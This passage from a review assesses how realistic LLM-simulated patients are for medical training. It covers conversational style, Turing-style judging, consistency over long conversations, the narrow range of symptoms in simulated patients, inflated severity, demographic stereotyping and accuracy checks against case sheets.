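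| Similarity of reply to question, general program | 0.597 | 0.665 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.730 |

Answer length varied most among the ten models. Mixtral, the oldest, used nearly seven times as many words as the human patients. But newer models were not reliably better: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 41.3 words, about three times as many as the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Excess length is probably the easiest fault to fix, since a developer can ask for shorter answers.

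All ten LLMs used too few interjections, and counting them per reply understates the problem for models with longer replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks fairly human at 0.89 per reply, but its replies averaged 36 words, so it used about 2.5 interjections per hundred words, against 8.7 for the human patients. All ten also used a more varied vocabulary than the humans did, since people describing a cough tend to repeat the same few words.

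Adding filler words doesn't necessarily make a simulated patient hesitant. In *AI-Simulated Clinical Consultations*, Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, to use them. Playing a teenager who had harmed herself, the model said "like" and "you know" but told the doctor the whole story in answer to one open question. The assessors noted that real patients hold back more. Counting filler words won't detect this kind of hesitation, which depends on what the patient leaves unsaid at first.

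Every LLM also stayed closer to the question than the human patients did. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026) includes an example interview. The clinician runs through a list of symptoms, and GPT-4o, playing the patient, begins seven consecutive answers with "No, I haven't", usually followed by the symptom just mentioned. Any one of these answers would sound normal, but most people would have switched to "no" or "nope" by the third.

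This measure can mislead when used alone, though. According to the clinical program, Mixtral was the LLM most like a human in this respect, but it did worst on nearly everything else. It probably scored well here because a 90-word reply strays so far that little of it relates to the question.

In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, GPT-4o's answers had an average similarity of 0.871 to the human answers. This is much weaker evidence of a close match than it seems, because the program gives high scores even to texts with different meanings. In the ten-model study, which used the same program and the same collection of interviews, a human answer had a similarity of 0.841 to the question before it. The LLMs also had an advantage on content, because the annotators had written the case sheets from the human answers.

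The difference in emotion labels was less expected. Human replies were labelled neutral 69% of the time, compared with about 51% for the LLMs, whose replies showed more fear, disgust and sadness. One possible explanation is that the human patients were speaking aloud. A person can sound frightened while saying "it started on Tuesday", but the program classified only the words and would probably have labelled them neutral. An LLM that writes text can convey fear only through its wording. If so, part of the gap comes from comparing transcribed speech with text that was never spoken, and a simulated patient with a synthetic voice might need less emotional wording than one that trainees read on a screen.

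Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human patients overall. It matched the length of their speech and differed significantly from them on only 6 of the 13 kinds of word, while most of the other models differed on 12 or 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was closest in meaning and in how often it repeated words, but its speech was longer. Changing the temperature made almost no difference. All ten models had successors by late 2026, so the rankings matter less than the faults the models shared.

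Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues recommend their measures as a first screen before expert review, but did not check them against human judgement. A difference can be statistically significant over a thousand replies without any listener noticing it.

### Telling generated patients from human ones

Another way to find out whether the differences matter is to ask people to identify the machine. Alan Turing proposed such a test in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Studies of simulated patients usually use a simpler version where the judges only read existing dialogue.

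In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, which began as a 2025 workshop paper, GPT-4o played 44 patients based on the recordings by Fareez's team. Fifty psychology undergraduates then read 20 pieces of dialogue, half with a human patient and half with a generated one, and labelled each patient as human or generated. They identified the generated patients correctly 42% of the time. Since guessing would give 50%, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues conclude that the generated patients met the classical criterion for passing the Turing test.

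That conclusion is too strong, because the 42% covers only the generated patients, which were half of the items. The students labelled 81% of the human patients correctly, so they were evidently inclined to answer "human" regardless of what they read. A student who always answered "human" without reading anything would score 0% on the generated patients and 100% on the human ones, and the LLM would pass the 50% criterion with the best possible result.

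A fairer comparison is how often the students called each kind of patient human. Half of them worked without help and answered "human" for 78% of the human patients and 68% of the generated ones. They could only just tell the difference, with an overall accuracy of 55%. The other half first read a short hint that computer-generated replies tend to be more formal, avoid fillers and repeated words, and are sometimes longer. They answered "human" for 85% of the human patients and 48% of the generated ones, and their accuracy was higher, at 68%.

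A few sentences of advice more than tripled the gap, from 10 percentage points to 36. Length can't have been much help, because the generated replies in this study were slightly shorter on average than the human ones (about 12.5 words against 13.8). The formal tone and missing fillers were more likely the useful clues, which suggests that people can notice at least some of the differences in the ten-model study once they know about them. Trainees who use a simulator every week may well learn to notice them without advice.

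Results also depend on who the judges are. Psychology students have probably not heard many people describe lung disease to a doctor. Saggar's team asked three clinicians and three patient volunteers to assess the same four conversations. The volunteers found the simulated patient authentic in 10 of 12 judgements, and the clinicians in 6 of 12. It isn't obvious which group to believe, because clinicians have listened to far more patients but the volunteers have experience of being patients.

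Another problem is that the questions were fixed in advance. In the interview with the seven denials, the clinician says the patient mentioned a wheeze. The human patient presumably had, but the generated patient had not. It accepted the claim anyway and said the wheeze was worst at night, where a real person might have questioned it. A judge who reads a dialogue built on someone else's questions learns little about how the generated patient would handle a trainee's own.

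In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) had a better human comparison because their patients were real. They analysed 2,053 conversations between patients and a health chatbot, then built a patient simulator with separate settings for clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. Fifteen human graders who tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones were right 55% of the time. This is good evidence that an LLM can imitate people typing their symptoms to a chatbot, which is what the team needed to test chatbots. It is weaker evidence that an LLM can imitate a patient talking face to face with a medical student, because people type to software differently from how they talk to a doctor.

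A Turing-style test is most informative when the simulated patient fails, because the judges can then say what gave it away. A pass shows only that those judges didn't notice a difference in the excerpts they saw. A simulator may not need to pass to be useful for training. Students usually know they are practising with software, just as they know that a standardized patient isn't ill. A detectable difference does harm if it changes what students practise, and slightly formal grammar probably doesn't change that.

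### Holding together over many turns

A simulated character can sound human in a single reply but stop following the conversation after twenty. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) looked for such a decline in a negotiation exercise from a company that makes communication training. The trainee plays a customer renewing a software contract, and the simulated character is a supplier who wants to raise the price. The company had written the exercise as a decision tree with one best-practice path. A small version of Llama 3, which Lu's team had trained further on 90 scenarios, wrote an alternative to each of 23 supplier lines on that path.

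Thirty-eight people took part, half from the researchers' social networks and half from a recruitment website. Each read about half of the negotiation. At every turn, they saw the human line and the generated one in random order and chose the better fit. Afterwards, they rated both lines on criteria such as naturalness, fit with the context and overall quality.

Lu and colleagues report that the generated lines got worse as the negotiation went on while the human lines got better. Their statistics support the improvement in the human lines much more strongly than the decline in the generated ones. If the human script was the baseline of the analysis, as Lu and colleagues describe it in their second experiment, the human lines gained 0.027 points per turn on the five-point scale for overall quality. The trend for the generated lines was 0.029 lower, a loss of 0.002 points per turn, or about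 0.04 over the whole negotiation. Naturalness fell by about 0.1 on a three-point scale. By the last turn, the human lines were ahead by roughly two thirds of a point in overall quality, but nearly all of that gap opened because the human lines improved.

The participants' choices don't show a decline either. In 20 of the 23 turns, most participants preferred the human line, but the LLM's share of the votes had no significant trend and was highest (68%) at turn 19.

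Its worst result, 5% at turn 12, shows how the design put the LLM at a disadvantage. The customer has asked for compensation, and in the script the supplier offers a free consultant for two weeks. The LLM's supplier refuses, saying, "You have to see it my way, too. We can't give discounts." The customer's next line comes from the script either way, so the customer thanks the supplier for a suggestion that the LLM's supplier never made. A few turns later, the customer complains about an Excel workaround that only the scripted supplier had offered. A live trainee would have responded to the refusal. But the LLM's prompt included the customer's next line, so a more capable model might have steered towards it.

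Lu's team connect their result to research showing that LLMs lose track of information in long texts, but that explanation seems unlikely because the whole negotiation is only about a thousand words long. The scripted negotiation also has a plot, in which the supplier's price increase comes down from 18% to 16% and then 14%, and the two sides reach a deal. Participants' ratings of overall quality correlated more closely with how interesting a line was (0.66) than with how natural it was (0.50), so the script's scores may have risen because it was a good story. Two of the company's instructional designers, whom the team interviewed separately, disliked defensive replies even when they were plausible, though real suppliers are often defensive and some are dull. The human lines were professional teaching material, so generated lines could fall short of them and still be realistic.

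In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues had an LLM judge rate three more scenarios, covering motivational interviewing (a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change), selling and consulting. They first compared the ratings of four candidate judges with those of the 38 participants. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with a correlation of 0.52 for overall quality, but its ratings of the generated lines alone did not correlate with the participants'. After the team gave it six rated lines from the negotiation as examples, the correlation rose to 0.66, both for generated and human lines together and for generated lines alone.

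The judge preferred the human lines in all three scenarios. The gap in ratings again widened over the turns, as ratings of the human lines rose and those of the generated lines stayed level, though the widening narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). Even with the examples, the judge's ratings of how natural the generated lines were and how well they fitted the context barely correlated with the participants' ratings (0.06 and 0.12). Those were two of the qualities on which the first experiment had found the LLM falling behind, so the second experiment does little to confirm that finding.

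It is therefore still unclear whether LLM characters deteriorate in long conversations. One small model from 2024 failed to keep up with a professional script, but newer ones would probably do better. Medical interviews are also longer than this negotiation, averaging 52 questions in the ten-model study. The software in that study updated a summary of the patient's state every four questions to keep the story consistent. Comparing the first ten replies with the last ten would be a simple addition to such a study.

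### How real the human patients were

These comparisons use human speech as the standard, but in the studies of respiratory patients the humans were acting too. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari's team call them simulated patients, and sometimes "real" ones. They were resident doctors and senior medical students, mostly in their twenties, who had chosen their own cases and had no special training in playing patients. Fareez's team asked them to give vague answers to open questions and specific answers to direct ones. A doctor playing a patient also knows the purpose of each question, which most patients don't.

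The transcripts of human speech leave out some of the speakers' hesitations. In one published example, "I I have had this cough" became "I have had this cough". Because these hesitations were removed before the comparison with LLM dialogue, the real gap may be wider than the one in the table.

Trained standardized patients are more convincing. *Simulated consultations* (Atkins, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which these patients visited working doctors unannounced and the doctors didn't notice. This is a much harder Turing test than one based on reading excerpts. Yet Atkins and colleagues argue that simulated consultations still differ from real ones in ways that undetected visits and participants' impressions don't reveal. In examinations, for example, the candidate does 67% to 77% of the talking, more than doctors do in everyday consultations. The interviews by Fareez's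 team followed an examination format. If they share this imbalance, 12.9 words per reply is too low a target for an LLM, because it reflects how briefly patients speak in examinations.

The same doubt applies to the common expert criticism that LLM patients reveal too much. Pilnick, Trusson and colleagues (2018), in *Using conversation analysis to inform role play and simulated interaction*, describe a study in which medical students found real patients more willing than standardized patients to give information without constant prompting. Some of the talkativeness that seems excessive when LLM patients are compared with actors might therefore seem ordinary in a real patient. It may still be inappropriate for an exercise in asking questions, even if it is realistic.

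Acting also affects how professionals communicate. *The (in)authenticity of simulated talk* (Stokoe, 2013) compared the openings of real British police interviews with role-played ones from training and found the role-played versions exaggerated. In health care the evidence is mixed. One study in the review by Pilnick's team found that professionals showed similar communication skills with standardized and real patients, but *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in ‘simulated’ and ‘real-life’ consultations differ* (Bard, Forsberg and colleagues, 2023) found a difference in motivational interviewing skills.

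Evidence from call centres suggests that LLM dialogue differs from human speech even when the humans aren't acting. *Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2025) compared generated calls with real customer calls in four languages on 18 measures, including emotion, repetition and hesitation. It tested several generation methods, some of which added fillers and interruptions in a second pass. No method matched the real calls on every measure, and hesitation and emotional tone were among the persistent weak points, much as they were for the respiratory patients. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because the generated calls came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and another LLM did the measuring.

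Recordings of real consultations would make a better standard for medical training, although privacy rules make them hard to get. *Conversation Analysis Based Simulation (CABS)* (Pilnick, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how trainers of human actors already base simulations on patterns that researchers have observed in real interactions, instead of on an actor's idea of how patients talk. Developers could write an LLM's instructions from the same patterns, and evaluators could check its replies against them. For Atkins and colleagues, making simulated patients talk like real ones matters most in examinations, where a candidate who talks well to an imitation patient may get credit for talking well to real ones.

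## Realism across many simulated people: variety, severity and stereotypes

A class of students meets dozens of simulated people, who can be unrealistic as a group even if each one talks as a real person might. Suppose a teacher generates thirty patients with depression, and all thirty sleep badly, feel worthless, have no appetite and think about death. Some real patients have all of these symptoms, so no single transcript contains a mistake. But real patients differ from one another much more than these thirty do, and the teacher would have to compare the transcripts and count symptoms to notice.

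Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, found that psychiatric patients played by LLMs were individually plausible but much too ill as a population. Of those with raised depression scores, 97.3% satisfied the basic diagnostic rule that a depressed person must have low mood or a loss of interest. Across the whole simulated population, however, 18.2% scored high enough for treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

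An excess of ill patients might not matter in a depression course, which needs them, but another of Keough's findings would matter. When the same prompt was run twice, a third of the patients changed severity category, and one in five crossed the threshold between watchful waiting and treatment. Two students assigned the same patient could therefore see versions who need different care, even though both transcripts would look fine.

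### Two patients with the same score

The PHQ-9 is a common depression questionnaire in which people report how often they have had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 (not at all), 1 (several days), 2 (more than half the days) or 3 (nearly every day). A total of 5 to 9 counts as mild depression, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 to 27 as severe. Two invented patients, Nora and Tom, both score 18.

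| Symptom | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest in things | 2 | 3 |
| Low mood | 2 | 0 |
| Poor sleep | 2 | 3 |
| Tiredness | 2 | 3 |
| Change in appetite | 2 | 3 |
| Feeling worthless | 2 | 0 |
| Poor concentration | 2 | 3 |
| Restless or slowed down | 2 | 3 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

Nora says yes to every question, but Tom might come in about his sleep and say no when the student asks whether he feels down. A student who stops there will miss his depression, because they won't learn that he has also lost interest in nearly everything. A student who continues has to consider physical illnesses that cause tiredness and poor appetite, and has to ask about suicide without knowing what he will say.

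Students who only meet patients like Nora get no practice in any of this. They could mark every symptom as present without listening and be right all nine times. Doing the same with Tom would produce three errors, including a false record of suicidal thoughts.

There are 13,051 ways to answer the PHQ-9 that total 18, including Nora's. Of these, 84 consist of six 3s and three 0s, as Tom's does.

### Simulated patients with every symptom

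*The Average Patient* (2026), by researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University, measured how strongly LLMs tend to produce patients like Nora. It tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a one-line description, such as "You are a person living with moderately severe depression", and filled in the questionnaire as that person. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each severity, with and without a warning that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration. For comparison, they used the PHQ-9 answers of 41,714 adults in a US national health survey.

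They compared each simulated patient only with real people who had exactly the same total. Otherwise, a difference in the number of symptoms might just mean that one group was more depressed. Matching the totals isolates differences in how people reach them.

At PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, the LLMs answered "not at all" at most 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for real people. At least 99% of the LLMs' forms reported every PHQ-9 symptom other than suicidal thoughts, and the figure was the same on a similar questionnaire about anxiety. Among real people with the same totals, it was 47% to 62%.

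These figures also explain why someone reading one transcript at a time would not object. About half of real people with such totals have every symptom, so a simulated patient who has them all is ordinary. But even at 62%, the chance that ten unrelated people would all have every symptom is under 1%.

To measure variety, the researchers took two forms with the same total and added up the differences between their answers to each question. Nora and Tom are 12 points apart, and two patients who both answer as Nora did are 0 points apart. On the PHQ-9, at totals of 15 to 24, the LLMs' forms varied 3.0 to 8.6 times less than real people's. Across all the questionnaires, which also covered trauma, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and eating disorders, they varied 1.5 to 11 times less.

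National survey respondents are not necessarily patients, but the comparison also holds for a clinical group. Older adults entering a depression trial in rural China reported all nine symptoms even less often than survey respondents with the same total scores (2.5% against 5.0%).

On a questionnaire about bodily symptoms, however, the LLMs reported fainting spells only 21% of the time, compared with 76% for real people with the same total scores. The researchers think an LLM answers each question at the level typical of the named condition. Poor sleep is typical of depression, so every simulated patient with depression has it. Fainting seems unusual even for someone with many physical complaints, so the LLM tends to leave it out.

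To test whether human imitations of patients are also too neat, the researchers used data from a study in which university students filled in a 20-item questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms. Of these students, 69 had been injured, and 39 had not but were told to feign an injury to get a reduction in their tuition fees. The feigners answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores. The LLMs, playing genuinely injured students, did so at most 37% as often.

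A more detailed analysis found that the feigners, too, left out somewhat fewer symptoms than real patients, and 39 people in one study is a small sample. But the feigners had no training in playing patients, and they still knew that an injured person would not have every symptom on the list. An untrained human actor would probably know this too, so evaluators cannot excuse the LLMs' uniformity as a normal feature of acting.

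### How much a case sheet can tell the LLM

*The Average Patient* also describes a limit on how much simulated patients can vary. If a case sheet lists only "moderate depression", the LLM has no information about which symptoms the patient has, so patients can differ only through their case sheets or through chance in the LLM's answers.

Information theory measures both in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A case sheet that names one of four severities carries at most two bits, enough to tell four kinds of patient apart. A description picked from a set of 400 different ones carries up to 8.6 bits, enough for each of the 400 clients to answer differently.

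Chance added little variety, because the LLMs nearly always gave the same answer to the same question. Given one severity label, their completed forms were at most as varied as a set of 6 to 97 equally likely forms, depending on the model. Forms from real people with the same totals were as varied as a set of about 1,300 to 12,500. Raising the temperature had little effect in the one model the researchers tried this on.

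An LLM may fall short of this limit because it may not use everything on the case sheet. The researchers gave seven models more information in several ways. They used two published sets of descriptions: CACTUS, which contains intake forms for simulated counselling clients, and TalkDep, whose 12 detailed patients were written with clinical psychologists. The table shows the variation in PHQ-9 answers as a percentage of the variation among real people with the same total scores.

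| What the LLM received | Variation (median of seven models) |
|---|---|
| One line naming the severity | 16% |
| The same, with a name, age, job and source of stress | 23% |
| The same line, with a reminder that people differ | 29% |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% |
| CACTUS intake forms | 39% |
| TalkDep descriptions | 41% |
| Five real people's answer sheets as examples | 48% |

Adding a biography made the transcripts look more individual but hardly changed the symptoms. A simulated patient could be a divorced bus driver or a student who had just failed an exam and still give nearly the same answers. Teachers who judge variety by the backstories may therefore overestimate it.

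Larger models were not reliably better, and letting models reason before answering did not solve the problem. None of the 52 combinations of model and setting went above 57%. Stronger models released during 2026 may do better, but these results give little reason to assume so without testing.

Adding randomness is not a good solution, because real symptoms occur in combinations. For example, among people with the same total score, those who sleep badly are more likely to be tired. When the researchers randomly changed the LLMs' answers until they were as varied as real people's, the combinations became less realistic. A patient built this way would differ from the others but might not resemble anyone a clinician would meet.

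### Interviews and real symptom profiles

To test dialogue as well as questionnaire answers, the researchers interviewed simulated patients, asking one fixed question about each PHQ-9 symptom, and had another LLM score the transcripts. When the patients' descriptions named only a severity, 97.5% to 100% of the patients had all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with 49% to 85% of real people with the same total scores.

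At moderate severity and above, at least 95% of the simulated patients said they had thought of being better off dead. Among real people who score 15 to 24 on the questionnaire, 42% report such thoughts. Students who practise asking about suicide with the simulated patients almost never hear one deny these thoughts, so they don't learn to judge whether a denial is believable.

Five graduate students with no clinical training then rated 64 of the interviews without knowing how the researchers had set them up. They found all eight symptoms in each of the 14 interviews based only on a severity level, and they agreed closely with one another (weighted kappa of 0.79 to 0.87). The uniformity therefore did not come from the LLM that scored the transcripts.

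The most successful fix was to give the LLM one real person's nine survey answers as private background and tell it never to recite them as a list. The interviews then followed the given answers fairly well and recovered half to two thirds of the variation among the real people. The simulated patients lacked 18.8% of the eight symptoms, so it was possible to test whether an interviewer noticed the absences. An automated interviewer was right about the presence or absence of 96% to 98% of symptoms, while a program that marked every symptom as present would have been right about 81%. When patients were based only on a severity level, the interviewer and the program could not be told apart. A teacher using such patients would have the same trouble telling a careful student from one who marks every symptom as present.

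Some of the variation was probably lost because the LLMs made mild symptoms sound worse. When a patient's background listed a symptom as occurring on "several days", the graduate students rated it as more frequent in 75% of cases. The researchers also could not establish whether the interviews preserved the real combinations of symptoms.

Most training simulators use case sheets longer than a single line, so the problem may be smaller in a carefully written course than these results suggest. But a longer sheet doesn't help if it leaves most symptoms unmentioned. When LLMs played TalkDep patients with at least moderate depression, they reported unlisted symptoms at least as often as real people with the same totals did. A case author who wants a patient like Tom should therefore state that he does not feel low or worthless and has no thoughts of death.

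### More severe than intended

The LLMs in *The Average Patient* also overstated how ill their patients were. For mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, the median PHQ-9 totals were 12, 17, 21 and 25, which put each of the first three groups one category too high. The label "mild depression" may explain part of this, since doctors often diagnose depression only from a total of 10, and the label could mean a mild case of the diagnosed illness. But when the researchers dropped the label and described only mild effects on daily life, two models still produced patients who scored above the mild range at least 94% of the time.

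*Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* avoided ambiguous labels by programming a score for every symptom on the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which has ten items scored from 0 to 6. The patients, played by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a synthetic voice, were meant for training people who assess depression in clinical trials. Five experienced clinicians each interviewed the same four patients, whose programmed totals ranged from 14 to 39.

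The clinicians rated all four patients as more depressed than intended, by about half a point per item. Over ten items, this produced the mean absolute error of 5.80 points mentioned earlier, which is enough to move a patient into a different severity category. The clinicians' scores agreed well (ICC 0.90, though with only four patients the true figure could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.99), but raters can agree closely and still share the same error. After seeing a chart comparing their scores with the programmed ones, the clinicians still agreed, for all 20 interviews, that the patient had behaved consistently with its profile. They also gave high ratings for realism.

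The study offers two explanations. The LLM may describe symptoms more vividly than the programmed score requires, leading clinicians to score the symptoms too high. For example, a patient with a sleep score of 2 might talk at length about lying awake at three in the morning and sound like a 3. Alternatively, the LLM may be unable to write distinguishable dialogue for neighboring scores, so a patient programmed as a 2 actually describes the symptoms of a 3. In that case, the clinicians are scoring the dialogue correctly.

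The data cannot separate the two possibilities. There is also a third, that these clinicians tend to score everyone high, which the study did not check beforehand. A useful test would be to have the same clinicians score recordings of real patients whose ratings other experts had already agreed on. If they scored those accurately, the fault would more likely lie in the simulated patients. The inflated "several days" symptoms in *The Average Patient* also suggest that the simulated patients are at fault, because the error was in the same direction despite different raters, a different scale and different LLMs.

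The cause matters most when the software marks trainees against the programmed scores. If a patient programmed as a 2 really does describe a 3, the software will mark a trainee who correctly writes 3 as wrong. After enough practice, the trainee may learn to subtract a point, and then underrate real patients. Until developers fix the dialogue, it would be safer to mark trainees against the average score that experienced clinicians gave the same patient.

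### When a group difference becomes a stereotype

Models can default to the typical case for a patient's background as well as for symptoms. Yesil (2026), in *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes*, summarizes an audit posted as a preprint on medRxiv in September 2026. The audit simulated screening for PrEP, a medicine taken to prevent HIV. The researchers varied six demographic factors in every combination, which gave 216 kinds of patient, and ran 20 simulated conversations with fixed questions for each kind, 4,320 in total.

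Anal sex appeared in 100% of the gay men's cases, 83% of the bisexual men's and 3% of the heterosexual men's. Together, the six factors explained 32% of the variation in sexual risk. A patient's education explained 59% of the variation in their socioeconomic status.

Yesil concludes that the LLM exaggerated clinical reality, but the summary gives no real-world rates to compare these numbers with. Some differences between the groups are real. For example, gay men are more likely than heterosexual men to have anal sex, and people with more education tend to earn more. A simulator that removed these differences would also be inaccurate. The 100% figure is still suspicious, because no large real group is so uniform.

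*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measures the exaggeration using 36,000 generated patient descriptions and US disease statistics. For a given disease, it subtracts a group's share of real patients from its share of generated patients. If women were 60% of the real patients and 90% of the generated ones, the misrepresentation would be 30 percentage points. Women really would be the majority of patients, but the extra 30 points would be stereotype. Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* reports a possible source of the excess. In its written reasoning, one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, chose patients by citing associations between diseases and groups, without mentioning how common the diseases were in each group.

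Even an accurate group rate can mislead when someone applies it to an individual. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described identical neurological symptoms to three LLMs, changing only the patient's age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred 6.7% of young women to an emergency room and 96.7% of men the same age, and the other two models also referred young women less often. The LLMs tended to give the young women a diagnosis that is more common in women of childbearing age, and then treated their cases as less urgent. The study tested LLMs on triage rather than on playing patients, but a student could learn from a simulator to make the same substitution.

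Based on the audit's figures, in a course with equal numbers of gay and heterosexual male patients, a student who inferred from a patient's orientation whether he had anal sex, without ever asking, would be right 98.5% of the time. That student would be unprepared for a heterosexual patient who needs PrEP, or a gay patient who doesn't. Clinicians already make such assumptions, and *Assumptions about patients seeking PrEP* (Bunting, Feinstein and colleagues, 2022) discusses them as a possible contributor to the gap in PrEP prescribing between Black and White people.

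Evaluators can't detect stereotyping by rating transcripts one at a time. A gay man who has anal sex is a plausible patient, and so is a heterosexual man who doesn't, so evaluators have to measure how often the two characteristics occur together. This requires many simulated patients who differ in only one characteristic, and a real rate for comparison. Twenty conversations are enough to notice that every patient is the same, but estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100.

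Simpler problems can be found by counting. *Demographic biases in AI generated simulated patient cohorts* asked two older OpenAI models for 250 UK patients each, without specifying age, sex or ethnicity. One set was 92.8% male and contained only nine different names. Changing the prompting method may not correct such biases. According to the scoping review *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, having an LLM prompt itself changed which ethnic groups it assigned to diseases, but the results still did not match real disease rates.

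The patients in a course don't have to match the population. Ten cases can't, and a teacher may deliberately include more unusual patients than a clinic would see. The teacher can still use the count to check whether the mix is the one they intended.

Evaluators should also examine the case sheets separately from the conversations when an LLM produces both. In the PrEP audit, the LLM wrote case sheets in which women drank more alcohol than men, but played the women as drinking less than their case sheets implied. The two biases cancelled out in the conversations, so an evaluator who counted only what the patients said would have missed both. If a teacher replaced the generated case sheets with accurate ones, the role-play bias would remain and the simulated women would understate their drinking.

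## Accuracy and the categories of clinical error

An evaluator can check a simulated patient's accuracy by comparing each reply with the case sheet, medical knowledge, and what the patient has already said. A reply can agree with two of these and conflict with the third, so an evaluator who checks only one will miss errors.

Maria is an invented patient, aged 44, who has gallstones. According to her case sheet, she has had attacks of pain under her right ribs for three weeks. They follow fatty meals and last about an hour, and she feels sick during them but doesn't vomit. She takes ibuprofen for a sore knee and is allergic to penicillin. Nobody has told her about the gallstones. She thinks she has a stomach ulcer and has been drinking milk to heal it.

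Suppose Maria says her pain began two months ago. Gallstones can cause pain for that long, but her case sheet lists three weeks. Or suppose she says she has lost 30 kilograms since the pain began. Her weight isn't on the case sheet, but losing that much in three weeks isn't believable. Or she might tell the student that she cooks at a school and, ten minutes later, that she hasn't worked for a year. Neither statement conflicts with the case sheet or with medicine, but they contradict each other.

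### False beliefs and simulated doctors

When the student asks what she thinks is wrong, Maria says, "It's an ulcer. I'm drinking milk to heal it." Both claims are false, but the portrayal is accurate, as it was for the patient who was convinced that antibiotics cure colds. If Maria said instead that milk doesn't heal ulcers, she would be correct, but the portrayal would be inaccurate and the student would lose the chance to discover and correct her belief. Maria's beliefs don't have to be medically correct, but what happens to her body does, including which symptoms occur together and how fast they change.

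An LLM can also play a doctor in a simulator, such as a senior colleague whom the student phones for advice. If that colleague says Maria has an ulcer and should drink milk, the advice contains both a wrong diagnosis and a useless treatment.

Many published lists of medical AI errors are about this second role. The list in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which was revised after a panel of clinicians reviewed it, includes failing to ask for information or tests that the case requires. The list in *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) includes drawing invalid conclusions from correctly identified evidence and making claims that go further than the evidence allows. Maria does both when she decides that a pain after meals must be an ulcer, but she is still an accurate patient. Evaluators therefore can't use a list written for AI doctors on AI patients without changing it.

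In *Quality Assessment of Large Language Model–Generated Medical Dialogue for Clinical Vignettes* (Yanagita, 2025), GPT-4o wrote 47 consultations in Japanese, each about a different disease that medical students must know, with 25 turns each for the doctor and the patient. Three internists scored the doctor and the patient separately in each consultation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The patients averaged 6.0 for medical accuracy and the doctors 5.6. On this scale, a 6 means the dialogue might need minor adjustments, and a 5 means some revision is desirable.

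The patients and doctors had different kinds of faults, although the difference of 0.4 looks small. Five physicians, including the three raters, discussed the dialogues that had lost points and found that some patients had not given the typical answers about what made their symptoms better or worse. The doctors' faults were more serious. Some made a diagnosis after asking too little, some based a diagnosis on test results that nobody had mentioned, and some promised to cure an incurable disease.

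Yanagita doesn't report how often each fault occurred, but other figures in the study give some indication. All three internists found a diagnosis in 45 of the 47 consultations but test results in only 27. At least 18 consultations therefore included a diagnosis but no test results that all three identified. Some of those diagnoses needed no tests. Doctors usually diagnose migraine, for example, from what the patient tells them.

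The patients' score of 6.0 is based on the internists' judgment of whether each patient's statements fitted the typical onset, symptoms and course of the disease, not whether they agreed with a case sheet. A patient could therefore lose points for following an unusual case sheet, or score 7 while contradicting the sheet in a typical way. Simulated patients with depression already tend to be too typical, which would raise their scores on this criterion.

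### Did the answer follow the script?

Holderried, Stegemann–Philipps and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT)–Powered Chatbot as a Simulated Patient*, compared replies with a case sheet directly. GPT-3.5 played a 48-year-old man with nausea, weight loss and fatigue, and 28 students interviewed him by typing in German. This produced 826 pairs of a question and an answer. One of the researchers coded every pair, and discussed the doubtful ones with a colleague, by asking three things:

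1. Did the script (the study's case sheet) cover the question?
2. Did the answer use information that the script stated, information that it implied, or made-up information?
3. Was the answer medically plausible for this patient?

The script explicitly covered 502 of the questions, and the answers to these almost always used information from it. Only 1.2% contained made-up information, compared with 9.8% for the 112 questions that the script covered partly or indirectly and 56.4% for the 195 that it didn't cover at all. In many of the remaining answers, GPT-3.5 based its reply on what the script implied. For instance, the patient said he had not had any laboratory tests.

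To rate plausibility, the researchers split answers that covered more than one topic, which gave 860 pairs. They rated 842 as plausible, 14 as rather implausible and 2 as very implausible, although the abstract gives 14 implausible answers in total. The researchers called seven of the 14 socially desirable. For example, the patient had been overweight for years and had failed at several diets, but told students that he ate a balanced diet. In another answer he denied the dizziness in his script, and in a third he said that losing weight had reduced his appetite. In four of the 16 implausible answers, the patient failed to stay in role, for example by asking the doctor "How can I help you?"

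The worst factual error was in how much water the patient said he drank. In the script, he drank 4 to 5 liters a day, an important sign of high blood sugar. When a student asked how much he drank in a week, he said 10 to 12 liters. That is about a liter and a half a day, which is normal, so a student who did the division would have missed one of the best clues in the case.

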